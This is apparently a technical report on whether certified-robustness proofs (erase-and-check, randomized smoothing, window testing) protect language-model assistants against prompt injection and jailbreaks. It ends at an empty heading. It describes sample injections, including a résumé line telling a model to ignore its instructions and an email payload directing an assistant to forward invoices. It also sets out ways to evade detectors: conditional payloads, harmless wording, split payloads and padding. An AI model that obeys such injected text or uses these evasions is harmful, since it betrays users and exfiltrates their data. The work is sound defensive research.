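# Certified robustness methods applied to prompt injection and their limits

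## What prompt injection is and what a robustness certificate promises

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The attacker places text in material the model processes, causing the model to follow the attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. A robustness certificate is a proof that a stated property of a model, most often its decision about some input, holds for every attack within stated limits. Researchers first developed these proofs for image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by altering pixels slightly, and later adapted them to text, including filters that screen requests to a language model. An instruction hidden in an email differs from the attacks those certificates cover, and whether the proofs apply to it depends on exactly what they prove.

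### Instructions inside documents

A language model reads text as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That sequence includes the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and any document the request concerns. Current models do not reliably separate the trusted instructions from the untrusted text around them. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, identifies this weakness as the root of prompt injection. The problem is worse for agents, which are language models that can act through tools such as a mail client or a web browser, because reading outside material is part of their ordinary work. Any outside text the model reads, whether an email, a web page or the result of a tool call, is an untrusted document.

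*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) formally defines prompt injection. An application has a target task, made up of an instruction and data, and the attacker modifies the data so that the application carries out an injected task instead. In the paper's example, a hiring manager asks a model whether an applicant has three years of experience with a programming library. The applicant adds a line to the résumé, perhaps in white letters on a white background, telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and print "yes". Under this threat model, which is the exact set of changes the attacker can make, the applicant can put any text into the data but cannot change the manager's instruction or the model.

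The résumé trick is an indirect prompt injection because the attacker plants the text in a document that someone else's model reads. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the application, for instance to override the operator's instructions.

Defenses can be compared on a simple case in which an assistant can summarize and forward mail from a user's mailbox. The user asks for a summary of a 400-token email. An attacker, who may be the sender or anyone whose words ended up in the quoted thread, has added a 60-token payload telling the assistant to forward the user's recent invoices to an outside address, so the assistant reads 460 tokens. The attack succeeds if the assistant forwards the invoices, but not if it merely mentions the odd request in its summary. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a study of injection detectors, likewise does not count quoting,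 describing or translating an injected instruction as obeying it.

In a jailbreak, by contrast, the attacker is the user rather than a third party. They use a prompt to get the model to produce content that its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a bomb.

### Why researchers wanted proofs

Designers usually test a defense on a collection of known attacks and report how many get through. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested whether these figures are reliable by attacking 12 published defenses, each with methods fitted to it. Ten guard against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Some rely on careful prompting, such as marking off parts of the input or repeating the user's request after the document. Others train the model on sample attacks or put a separate detector in front of it. Another two use a check that the attacker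 supposedly does not know about.

Every attack ran as a loop that proposed candidate texts, scored them by how the defended system responded, and kept the most promising ones to revise. The team ran this loop in four ways. The first followed gradients, the mathematical signal also used to train models. The second trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning. In the third, which the team calls search, a language model used the feedback to rewrite earlier attempts, for up to 800 queries. The fourth was a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

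Most of the defenses had originally reported near-zero attack success rates, but the adaptive attacks succeeded against most of them more than 90% of the time. Two of the prompting defenses had let through as little as 1% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks for agents, but search-based attacks succeeded against both more than 95% of the time. The attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, rose from 2% to 96%. Attacks succeeded against three of the four detectors more than 90% of the time. The fourth, PIGuard, held the attack success rate to 71%, but it also cut the share of legitimate tasks that an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

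Together, the human competitors broke all 29 scenarios that both they and the search method attempted, while search broke 69%. Pooling everyone's attempts somewhat favors the humans; the best single competitor to attempt all 29 broke 75%. The results also depended on the underlying model. With OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini in place of Gemini, search beat one of the prompting defenses only 47% of the time. Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures do not rank the defenses, because they tested different defenses on different benchmarks.

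People who had worked on image classifiers had seen this before. The 2020 paper *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes years of proposed defenses that their designers had tested only against weak, fixed attacks and that stronger attacks quickly broke. The later study also had a precedent in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, in which Zhan, Fang and colleagues bypassed eight defenses with success rates above 50%.

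A later paper, *SecPO* (2026), trains a model on strong attacks instead of simple templates. The best of three adaptive attacks succeeded against it 13.3% of the time, compared with 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign. This is a large improvement, but a different attack might succeed more often, and testing more attacks cannot rule that out.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* that testing gives an upper bound on robustness, while a proof gives a lower bound. If an attack breaks a defense on 40 inputs out of 100, the defense is robust on at most 60, and perhaps on far fewer, because the attack may have missed some weaknesses. Their experiments show how loose this upper bound can be. Their strongest jailbreak attack reduced the robustness of most ordinary defenses to nearly 0%, but defenses that randomly alter the input still appeared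 more than 60% robust when the attacker could add 20 tokens. Chen and colleagues do not believe the second result, since 20 tokens are enough to recast a harmful request as a harmless one. They think the randomness made the attack less effective without removing the weakness. Later attacks cannot reduce a proven lower bound as long as they stay within the threat model.

A defense described as "provable" can still be broken. MELON, one of the 12 broken defenses, has the word in its paper's title. It runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarize, and raises an alarm if both runs make the same tool call. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time without access to these details. With access, it found payloads that told the model to ignore the malicious order if the task was a summary, and its success rate rose to 95%. MELON's proof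 does not cover conditional payloads like these.

### What a certificate states

A certificate in the strict sense is one sentence with a "for every" in it: for every changed input within budget $r$, the decision stays the same. In symbols, with $F$ for the decision procedure, $x$ for the original input and $D$ for a measure of how much the attacker changed,

$$\text{for every } x' \text{ with } D(x,x') \le r:\quad F(x') = F(x).$$

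The sentence has four parts, and a change in any of them makes it a different guarantee.

The certificate applies to $F$, which may be a detector that labels text, the language model itself, or a whole application. Often $F$ is a modified version of one of these. In randomized smoothing, a common technique, $F$ runs a base model on many randomly altered copies of the input and decides by the average or majority of the results, so the guarantee covers that procedure, not a single run of the base model.

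The property is what must stay fixed. In most published work it is a label such as "harmful". For the mail assistant, it could be that the summary stays the same word for word, or only that the assistant sends no mail. The first is much harder to prove, and requiring it would also prevent the assistant from warning the user about the odd request.

Together, $D$ and $r$ define the threat model. Adding 60 tokens at the end of an email, adding them anywhere, and replacing 60 existing tokens are separate threat models, and a proof for the first does not cover the other two. The certificate also guarantees nothing about attacks that exceed the budget $r$, so an attack of $r+1$ tokens may succeed or fail.

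The anchor $x$ is the input at which someone computes the certificate. For the mail assistant, a natural choice is the 400-token email before the attacker changed it, but a running system receives only the altered 460-token version. Researchers can compute certificates at clean anchors because their test sets record what the attacker added.

Two numbers summarize the results. The certified radius is the largest budget for which the certificate holds at a given anchor. In the form that Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, write it,

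$$R(x) = \sup\{\, r \ge 0 : F(x') = F(x) \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } D(x,x') \le r \,\}.$$

For text, the radius is usually a count of tokens. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026), for example, defines it as the greatest number of token edits that provably cannot change the decision. The certified radius is often smaller than the true distance to the nearest successful attack, so a small radius can reflect a weak model or a weak proof. Certified radii for text are small. On a standard set of harmful requests, Chen and colleagues certified a safety detector based on GPT-4o to an average radius of 2.02 replaced tokens.

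A radius only measures stability, and a detector that labels everything "clean" is perfectly stable. Certified accuracy corrects for this. It is the share of test inputs on which the decision is correct and provably remains correct under every attack within the budget. Delattre and Cao (2025), in *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*, express it for $n$ test inputs $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$ as

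$$\mathrm{CA}(r) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,F(x') = y_i \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } D(x_i,x') \le r\,\big].$$

If a detector labels 90 of 100 test prompts correctly, and 55 of those 90 have a certified radius of at least three tokens, its certified accuracy is 90% at budget zero and 55% at budget three. Certified accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows, so it never exceeds the accuracy without an attack.

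### Two attacks under one name

Several papers on certification claim to defend against prompt injection but certify robustness to something else. Delattre and colleagues name "prompt-injection via suffix attacks" as their main threat to text. In their experiments, the attacker appends tokens to the text half of a hateful image-and-text pair, and the certificate guarantees that the filter still labels the pair "Unsafe". The tutorial by Delattre and Cao introduces slides headed "Certified Defense against Prompt Injection" with a request for instructions on building an explosive, followed by a string of nonsense words. That example comes from *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), which calls such attacks jailbreaks. The more recent *Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* also uses the term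 "jailbreak" throughout its abstract.

The label matters because the two attacks have different anchors, the inputs whose verdicts a certificate protects. In a jailbreak, the anchor is the harmful request, and the attacker adds text to disguise it. The filter correctly judges the request alone as harmful, and the defender wants that verdict to hold whatever the attacker appends. The standard certificate fits because it guarantees this stability. Kumar and colleagues' method deletes tokens and tests what remains, because removing the added text leaves the harmful request.

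In a prompt injection, the original text is benign and the added text is harmful. A good detector labels the 400-token email "clean", but the right label becomes "injected" once the attacker inserts the payload, so the defender needs the verdict to change. A certificate for the clean email with a radius of 60 inserted tokens would prove that the detector misses every payload of up to 60 tokens, including this one. Deleting tokens does not help in the same way either, because removing the payload leaves a harmless message.

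One way around this is to start from an email that already contains a payload and prove that the verdict "injected" survives a few further edits. Such a proof has the same form as a jailbreak certificate, and it stops an attacker who slightly alters a known payload. But the attacker in the threat model of Liu and colleagues can write any payload, and a new 60-token instruction may be dozens of edits away from every payload in the test set.

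The alternative keeps the clean email as the anchor and certifies the assistant's behavior instead of a detector's label. It guarantees that the assistant sends no mail, whatever the attacker inserts within the budget. A user would want this guarantee, but the budget has to cover the entire payload, so a radius of two or three tokens is useless against a 60-token instruction.

Detectors built to recognize harmful wording can also miss injections whose wording is harmless. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three widely available detectors, each with its alarm threshold set to flag about 1% of harmless prompts. Some of the attacks were inoffensive instructions, placed inside emails and tables, that changed how the model should respond, for example by answering in emoji or in another language. All three detectors classified these as harmless with near-certainty. In a follow-up experiment,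 Biswas varied the wording of the instruction separately from its placement in a document and traced the failures to the wording, because the detectors reacted to harmful content and not to the presence of a foreign instruction. The detectors are small, but a larger language model acting as judge failed in the same way.

An order to forward invoices would also be legitimate if the user typed it. It is an attack only because it comes from someone else's email. If the base detector classifies such a payload as clean, a certified procedure built around that detector can prove at most that small edits will not change this incorrect classification.

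## Erase-and-check, which deletes tokens and tests what remains

Erase-and-check clearly shows that a certified procedure depends on the detector inside it. Kumar and colleagues published the method in 2023 (the Conference on Language Modeling accepted it in 2024) and call it the first framework with a certifiable guarantee against adversarial prompts. It wraps an existing safety filter that labels text harmful or safe. For each deletion on a fixed list, the procedure removes those tokens from the request and runs the filter on what remains. It rejects the request if the filter labels any of these shortened versions harmful.

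### Three ways to erase

In the simplest mode, called suffix mode, the attacker may only append tokens to the end of a harmful prompt. The defender chooses a maximum erase length $d$. The procedure runs the filter on the whole input, then on the input without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to $d$ tokens. It rejects the input as soon as the filter flags any of these $d+1$ versions and otherwise accepts it. In Kumar and colleagues' explosives example, the nonsense suffix is six words long, so the sixth deletion restores the original request, and later deletions remove words from the request itself.

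In insertion mode, the attacker may place one contiguous block of tokens anywhere in the prompt. The block's position and length are unknown, so the procedure deletes every contiguous block of up to $d$ tokens, one block at a time. An input of $n$ tokens yields about $nd$ versions. If the attacker may insert $k$ separate blocks, the number grows as $(nd)^k$.

Infusion mode lets the attacker scatter single tokens through the prompt. The procedure must then try deleting each subset of up to $d$ tokens, and their number grows on the order of $n^d$. Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack that worked this way and included the mode to show that the framework could cover it.

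The table gives these counts for a 16-token request with 20 added tokens and for the 400-token email with its 60-token payload. The counts exclude the one extra run on the full input.

| Mode | Where the added tokens may go | Growth | 36-token prompt, $d=20$ | 460-token email, $d=60$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | At the end | $d$ | 20 | 60 |
| Insertion | One block, anywhere | about $nd$ | 530 | 25,830 |
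| Infusion | Anywhere, singly | order of $n^d$ | about 55 billion | more than $10^{76}$ |

### Why the certificate holds

Let $h(Q)$ be 1 if the filter flags the text $Q$ as harmful and 0 if it does not. In suffix mode the procedure computes

$$\mathrm{EC}_d(Q) = \max_{0 \le i \le d} h(Q \text{ without its last } i \text{ tokens}).$$

Take a harmful prompt $P$ and let the attacker append any sequence $\alpha$ of at most $d$ tokens. One of the versions on the list has exactly $|\alpha|$ tokens removed, and that version is $P$. A maximum is never smaller than any of its terms, so

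$$\mathrm{EC}_d(P+\alpha) \ge h(P) \quad \text{for every } \alpha \text{ with } |\alpha| \le d.$$

The same argument works in the other two modes, because their lists also include the deletion that removes the attacker's tokens and nothing else. Averaging both sides over a collection $\mathcal{H}$ of harmful prompts gives the theorem in Kumar and colleagues' paper:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mathcal{H}}[\mathrm{EC}_d(P+\alpha)] \ge \mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mathcal{H}}[h(P)].$$

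The inequality means that the filter's accuracy on clean harmful prompts is a lower bound on the procedure's accuracy under attack. If the filter's output is partly random, as a language model's often is, $h(P)$ becomes the probability that the filter flags $P$, and the inequality still holds.

The defender can therefore compute the certificate without any attacks, by running the filter on clean harmful prompts and counting how many it catches. The certificate holds regardless of how the attacker found $\alpha$ or what the attacker knows about the filter.

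The bound on certified accuracy does not depend on the erase length $d$. A filter that catches 92% of clean harmful prompts has a certified accuracy of 92% against any number of added tokens up to $d$. Raising $d$ extends the guarantee to more added tokens without lowering the figure. Erase-and-check has an advantage over smoothing here, because a majority vote over the same deletions could certify suffixes of at most $d/2$ tokens.

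Erase-and-check lets a safe prompt through only if the filter clears every version of it. A larger $d$ adds versions to check without removing any, so it can increase false alarms but not reduce them, and each extra version requires another run of the filter. A filter that flags everything has a certified accuracy of 100% on harmful prompts but is useless. The certified accuracy on harmful prompts therefore means little without the measured accuracy on safe ones, for which there is no certificate.

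### What the 2023 experiments certified

Kumar and colleagues took their harmful prompts from AdvBench, a set of 520 short requests for things like fraud tutorials and hacking programs. The requests average about 16 tokens, and the longest has 33. The team also had ChatGPT write 520 safe prompts of similar length, such as a request to explain supply and demand.

The team built the filter in two ways. The first used Llama 2, a chat model from Meta, with an instruction to answer "harmful" or "not harmful". The instruction said to choose "not harmful" when a text was unclear or too short and incomplete, which matters because most erased versions are fragments. The second used DistilBERT, a small text classifier that the team trained on 400 harmful and 400 safe prompts and tested on the remaining 120 of each. The training set also included erased versions of the safe prompts, labeled safe, so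 that the classifier would let fragments pass. The team did not add fragments of harmful prompts, since a piece of a harmful request may not be harmful.

Llama 2 flagged 92% of the clean harmful prompts, and DistilBERT flagged all 120 in its test set. By the theorem, 92% and 100% are also the certified accuracies in all three modes. The team cites an earlier result in which a 20-token suffix cut GPT-3.5's accuracy on harmful prompts to as low as 16%. The 100% applies exactly to the 120 test prompts, which came from the same collection as the training data. Even if they were a random sample of all harmful requests, the result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true miss rate of up to about 2.5%.

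In suffix mode, with erase lengths of up to 30 tokens, the procedure correctly labeled about 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and about 98% with DistilBERT. In insertion mode, Llama 2's accuracy fell faster because it had more fragments to misjudge, and the team could raise its erase length only to 12 before accuracy and running time became much worse. DistilBERT reached 30 tokens, with 98.3% of safe prompts labeled correctly in 0.30 seconds each. In infusion mode, the team limited Llama 2 to three erased tokens and DistilBERT to six. At six, DistilBERT labeled 99.2% of safe prompts correctly but took an average of 28 seconds per prompt on an NVIDIA A100 graphics processor, compared with 0.32 seconds at two.

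DistilBERT's insertion results probably make the method look better than it would on longer text. Its accuracy is identical at erase lengths of 10, 20 and 30, and the time per prompt barely changes, from 0.28 to 0.30 seconds, probably because the safe prompts average only 14 tokens. Once the erase length $d$ exceeds the length of the prompt, there is nothing more to delete, so a larger $d$ adds no checks. On a document of several hundred tokens, increasing $d$ would keep adding checks, which would take more time and create more opportunities for a false alarm.

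Kumar and colleagues also tested three faster variants, none of which has a certificate, on machine-optimized suffixes of up to 20 tokens. RandEC checks a random sample of the erased versions, and it detected more than 90% of the attacks when it checked 30% of the erased versions. GreedyEC repeatedly deletes the token whose removal most raises the filter's "harmful" score, and it detected more than 94% in nine rounds. GradEC uses the filter's gradients to choose which tokens to delete, and it detected 76% in 100 rounds.

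RandEC's result suggests that these suffixes were fragile. A 30% sample includes the original prompt only about 30% of the time, so most of the detections must have come from other versions, with part of the suffix still attached or part of the request missing. If a suffix worked until its last token was erased, RandEC could be relied on to detect the attack little more than 30% of the time.

Llama 2 and DistilBERT are old models, and a current language model would probably make a better filter. That would raise the certified accuracy and reduce the false alarms per check, but it would not change the number of checks.

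### The same procedure on an email

In insertion mode with $d=60$, one of the 25,830 deletions removes exactly the payload from the 460-token email and leaves the original 400 tokens. Those tokens are harmless, so the filter correctly passes them and $h(P)=0$. The theorem then guarantees only that $\mathrm{EC}_d(P+\alpha) \ge 0$, which holds for any procedure, even one that never raises an alarm. Replacing the harmful-content filter with an injection detector does not help, because a good detector also passes the clean email.

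The procedure might still flag the message, because every other version on the list contains at least part of the payload and the filter may recognize one of them. That would be ordinary detection with no proof behind it. The assistant also cannot pick out the clean version to read, because nothing distinguishes it from a version that still contains half the payload and has lost the date of a meeting.

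The proof works only if deleting the attacker's addition leaves something the filter recognizes. Some jailbreaks don't meet this condition, because a request written from the start as a role-play has no separate addition to delete. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested erase-and-check on prompts of this kind and found that attacks succeeded equally often whether it erased 10% or 50% of the prompt.

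### Testing windows instead of deletions

The argument works if the two texts exchange roles. The payload becomes the text to recover, and the rest of the email becomes the text to erase. Deleting one stretch from the front of the email and another from the back leaves a contiguous window, so the reversed procedure runs an instruction detector on every contiguous window of up to $w$ tokens and raises an alarm if the detector fires on any of them. Kumar and colleagues do not propose this. The reversal, its proof and the false-alarm calculation below are this report's own reasoning, not published results.

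Let $g(u)$ be 1 if the detector recognizes the text $u$ as an injected instruction and 0 otherwise. For a document $x$, the procedure computes

$$M_w(x) = \max\{\, g(u) : u \text{ is a contiguous window of } x,\ |u| \le w \,\}.$$

If the payload $q$ has at most $w$ tokens, then for any texts $a$ and $b$ placed before and after it,

$$M_w(a+q+b) \ge g(q),$$

because $q$ is itself one of the windows. There is no budget on $a$ and $b$. The attacker can write all of the surrounding text and make it as long as they like, and the procedure will still flag any payload that the detector recognizes on its own. Averaged over a collection of payloads, the detector's hit rate on bare payloads is a lower bound on its hit rate in any documents whatever.

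The guarantee addresses a weakness found in real detectors. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, tested eleven injection detectors, most of which read 512 tokens at a time, on legal contracts. They scored each payload alone and inside 60 contracts. ProtectAI v1 detected three of four typical injection payloads alone, but flagged only 2% of the contracts containing those three. PIGuard detected all four alone and flagged 54% of the contracts containing them. Biswas measured the same effect on ProtectAI v1's successor, ProtectAI v2. Its score for a politely worded injected instruction fell from 0.523, just above the vendor's default alarm threshold of 0.5, to 0.070 when the instruction was placed inside a document. Meaningless padding of the same length raised the score, so the document's benign content caused the drop, not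 its length. Testing windows of the text separately would remove this effect, because one window contains only the payload.

Malware researchers have used the same logic for some time. An attacker can easily add harmless content to a malicious program but cannot easily remove the parts that do the damage. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) shows that a detector can be certified if it uses features the attacker can only increase and its score never falls when a feature increases. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, take a maximum over a program's features, so that benign additions cannot cancel the malicious evidence. They also note that such detectors often lose considerable accuracy on clean data, because benign features no longer count in a program's favor. Window testing has the same drawback. If a security newsletter quotes an injection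 as a warning, the sentence that makes the quotation harmless lies outside the window.

In text, unlike in a set of program features, the attacker can also put half the payload in the first paragraph and half in the last, so that no 60-token window contains both. Testing every pair of separate fragments would cover this case, but the number of checks then grows quickly, as it does for erase-and-check with several insertions. The guarantee also excludes payloads longer than $w$, unless a part no longer than $w$ triggers the detector.

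The largest gap is the detector itself, because window testing cannot catch a payload that the detector misses even in isolation. If $g(q)=0$, the inequality again guarantees only that the result is at least zero. The attacker writes $q$ from scratch and can keep rewriting it until the detector passes it and the assistant still follows it. Heimann and colleagues' results suggest this is not difficult. They also wrote five payloads in the style of contract clauses. Seven of the eleven detectors left most clean contracts unflagged, and none of those seven flagged more than two of the five clauses, even when the clauses were tested alone.

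### False alarms on clean mail

An email of $n$ tokens has $n-k+1$ contiguous windows of length $k$. For a clean 400-token email and windows of up to 60 tokens, the total is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{60} (401-k) = 60\cdot 401 - \frac{60\cdot 61}{2} = 22{,}230.$$

Suppose the detector wrongly flags one benign window in 10,000 and its errors are independent. A clean email then has a $0.9999^{22{,}230}$, or about 0.11, chance of passing all 22,230 checks, so the procedure flags about 89% of clean emails. Reducing that to 1% would require an error rate of at most about one window in 2.2 million. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) note in *LongPIBench* that an academic paper can exceed 10,000 tokens. Longer documents produce more false alarms, and a 10,000-token paper, with almost 600,000 such windows, would produce about 60 at the original error rate.

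The assumption of independence is wrong for real text. Two neighboring 60-token windows share 59 tokens, and a ten-token phrase in the middle of the email appears in full in 1,326 windows. If the phrase triggers the detector in one window, it will probably trigger it in many others. The average is still 2.2 false alarms per clean email, but they are concentrated in fewer emails. If they came in groups of 100, only about 2% of clean emails would contain any. The 89% figure is therefore probably too high for a detector with this error rate, and only a test on real mail can show by how much.

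The error rate may also be too optimistic. Business email is full of sentences such as "please forward the March invoices to Dana", which are normal between colleagues but look much like injected instructions when separated from the surrounding text. Many detectors also perform poorly on fragments. Heimann and colleagues tested detectors on progressively longer pieces of clean contracts, and two flagged nearly every piece once the length reached 16 to 24 tokens. Another, Prompt Guard 1, had a flag rate 37 percentage points higher on 64-token pieces than on 96-token pieces. A detector used for erase-and-check would need training on benign fragments, as DistilBERT had in the erase-and-check experiments.

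Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, built a detector called DeFuse that works in a similar way, though they do not claim a certificate for it. It targets delayed injections, which tell an assistant to act only after some later event, such as the user saying "thanks". DeFuse scores 15-word windows, moving forward five words at a time, and takes the highest score. On clean slices of real email, with the alarm threshold fixed at 0.5, its false-positive rate rose with length, reaching 100% at 2,000 words (398 windows).

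Moving five words at a time reduces the number of windows but weakens what the procedure can prove. A payload of up to 11 words always falls whole inside some window, but usually with a few neighboring words, which the attacker also chooses. A certificate would then require the detector to recognize the payload next to every possible choice of those words, which is a small version of the hiding problem the exhaustive test was meant to solve. There is little reason to accept this weakness for the sake of speed, because DeFuse takes 0.053 milliseconds per window on a laptop and at that rate would check all 22,230 windows of the 400-token email in a little over a second.

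A stricter threshold works better. At thresholds high enough to produce no false alarms in the test, DeFuse still caught at least 95.4% of the payloads at every length from 20 to 2,000 words. Szczepaniak and colleagues therefore recommend setting the threshold by document length, which is sensible for ordinary detection. But this conflicts with the window guarantee because the attacker controls the length. If the threshold rises as the email gets longer, an attacker can add harmless paragraphs until the threshold exceeds the payload's score. The proof then covers only payloads that score above the threshold for the longest document the system accepts.

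## Certificates from random masking, deletion and replacement of tokens

Erase-and-check blocks a harmless request if the detector wrongly flags even one of the versions it checks. Randomized smoothing averages the detector's verdicts over many noisy copies of the prompt and compares the average with a threshold, so a few wrong verdicts have little effect and an attacker has to shift the average. The certificates are proofs of a limit on how far changing a few tokens can shift it.

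### From noisy images to noisy text

The method comes from image classification, where Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published its best-known certificate in 2019. The defender adds random Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel, classifies the noisy image, and repeats this many times. The clean score $p_A$ is the share of noisy copies of the unattacked image that are labeled correctly. The attacker may alter the image by a distance $d$, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

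Noisy copies of the original form a round cloud centered on it, and noisy copies of the altered image form an identical cloud centered a distance $d$ away. If $d$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the clouds overlap heavily, so most noisy pictures could have come from either image. The base model treats a given picture the same way whichever image it came from.

The defender knows the clean score but assumes nothing else about the base model, so the proof has to cover the worst model that would produce that score. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, identifies it. The worst model is right on the pictures that the attack makes relatively less likely and wrong on those that it makes relatively more likely. With Gaussian noise, a flat boundary at right angles to the line between the two images separates these groups. Chen and colleagues rederive the resulting bound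 on the score under attack,

$$p_{adv} = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The correct label keeps its majority while $d$ is below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and a clean score of 0.99, the certified radius is about 1.16.

Text consists of discrete tokens, so random noise has to mask, replace or delete tokens rather than add numbers to them. The lemma still holds, but applying it requires a different calculation.

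### The knapsack calculation

Let $p(z\mid x)$ be the probability that the noise turns the text $x$ into the altered copy $z$. Chen and colleagues treat the search for the worst base model as a fractional knapsack problem, in which items can be taken whole or in part. Each possible copy $z$ is an item with weight $p(z\mid x)$, its probability without an attack, and value $p(z\mid x_{adv})$, its probability under attack. The worst model corresponds to the selection with a total weight of exactly $p_A$ and the lowest total value, which is the guaranteed score $p_{adv}$. To find this selection, they sort the copies by the ratio of value to weight, which measures how much likelier the attack makes each copy, and take those with the lowest ratios first until the total weight reaches $p_A$.

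Masking gives the simplest case. The noise independently replaces each token with a mask symbol with probability $\beta$, and the attacker replaces $d$ tokens of the original. In a share $\beta^d$ of the copies of the original text, the masks cover all $d$ of those positions. Such a copy is equally likely with and without the attack, so its ratio is 1. Every other copy shows at least one original token that the attacker has overwritten. The attacked text could never produce it, so its ratio is 0. These free copies have a total weight of $1-\beta^d$, and the worst model takes them first. Only the rest of the clean score survives:

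$$p_{adv} \ge p_A - (1-\beta^d).$$

Suppose the noise masks 90% of the tokens and the base model is right on every noisy copy, so $\beta = 0.9$ and $p_A = 1$. The guaranteed score is then $0.9^d$, which is 0.531 for six changed tokens and 0.478 for seven. With a threshold of 1/2, the certified radius is six. The radius falls to five if the clean score is 0.95, and to four if it is 0.9. Even these radii require the base model to judge the 400-token email from about 40 scattered tokens.

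Chen and colleagues call the bound "black-box tight", meaning that no proof using the same information could give a better one. The knapsack solution is itself a possible base model. When the clean score is 1, this model gives the wrong answer whenever its input contains any of the attacker's tokens and the right answer otherwise. Its clean score matches the real detector's, so the clean score alone cannot rule it out, and its score under attack equals the bound exactly. Real detectors are probably less sensitive to a single token, in which case their true robustness is higher than the certificate. Proving this would require more information, such as the model's scores on several reference texts or a limit on how sharply its output can change.

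The noise can also replace a token with a random one from the vocabulary. If the attacker changes one token, a noisy copy of the clean text keeps the original at that position with probability $1-\beta$. The attacked text can produce that token there only by a random draw, so the ratio is tiny but no longer zero. In most other cases the copy shows an unrelated token, which both texts produce equally often. The calculation is almost the same as for masking, and Chen and colleagues prove that the two certificates converge as the vocabulary grows. For equal clean scores and any realistic replacement rate, replacement never gives the smaller radius. With replacement, a clean score of exactly 1 also guarantees a score of 1 under attack, because every possible text is a possible noisy copy and the model must be right on all of them. Defenders cannot use this in practice, because a finite sample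 never establishes a score of exactly 1.

Besides a detector's output, Chen and colleagues consider averaging the probability that a model does not begin its reply with "sure", which jailbreaks commonly try to elicit, or a judge's verdict on the model's whole output. The judge's verdict would suit the mail assistant if the judge returned 1 whenever the assistant sends nothing. The researchers certified only detectors because they expect useful certificates for whole outputs to be hard to obtain without more information about the model.

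### Certified radii for harmful requests

Chen and colleagues tested 50 harmful requests from AdvBench. They estimated each clean score from a million noisy copies and used a 99% lower confidence limit in the formula, so each certificate holds with 99% confidence. With a tenth of all tokens replaced at random, the average radius was 2.02 replaced tokens for the detector based on GPT-4o, 1.54 for Llama-3-8B and 1.02 for Vicuna-7B. Masking gave similar figures.

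For requests this short, the certified radius has little room to grow. The team estimated by hand how many tokens can change while a request stays harmful, and the average was only 2.12. A detector with a much larger radius would have to keep flagging requests that were no longer harmful.

The radii also depend on an unusually low threshold. The smoothed detector flags a request if its average score reaches $4.6\times10^{-5}$, or 46 alarms per million copies when each verdict is yes or no. The team chose this value by testing benign prompts, but has no independent estimate of the resulting false-alarm rate. When they recalculated six representative cases with a threshold of 0.1 or 0.5, the average radius fell to zero. This is unavoidable under the masking bound because, with $\beta = 0.1$, changing one token limits the provable score to 0.1 even if the clean score is 1. An estimated clean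 score is always slightly lower than 1, so the provable score stays below both thresholds.

In a second experiment, the attacker changes tokens near the end of the prompt. The team left the first ten tokens of each request unchanged, appended 20 repetitions of a padding string, and applied noise to a quarter of the tokens after the tenth. The Llama-3-8B detector reached an average radius of 6.41 with replacement and 6.57 with masking. Under the formula, even a perfect detector could certify only seven changes, because $0.25^7$ is about $6.1\times10^{-5}$, just above the threshold, and $0.25^8$ is well below it. Using a newer model instead of Llama-3-8B would therefore add less than one token to the average radius.

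Adding more noise raises the largest radius that can be certified. Replacing half the tokens gave an average radius of 11.47, and replacing all of them gave an infinite radius, because the detector then classifies every prompt by its first ten tokens. Chen and colleagues warn that an infinite radius can be misleading, since a short addition after those ten tokens may change the meaning of the request.

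The figure of 6.41 counts replacements inside a padded region of fixed length, not the length of a suffix that the detector can withstand. The certificate does not cover insertions or deletions. This is a serious gap for email, because inserting one word at the front shifts every later token, and a position-by-position comparison then finds changes almost everywhere.

Longer inputs raise the certified radius, but by less than they raise the number of changes a request can undergo and remain harmful. The team repeated each request up to five times, so that an attacker would have to change several copies. Their estimate of the number of changes that leave a request harmful rose from 2.12 to 14.60, while the certified radius with a quarter of the tokens replaced rose only from 1.06 to 6.62. They attribute most of the widening gap to noise that ignores which tokens matter.

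### Averages, majorities and single alarms

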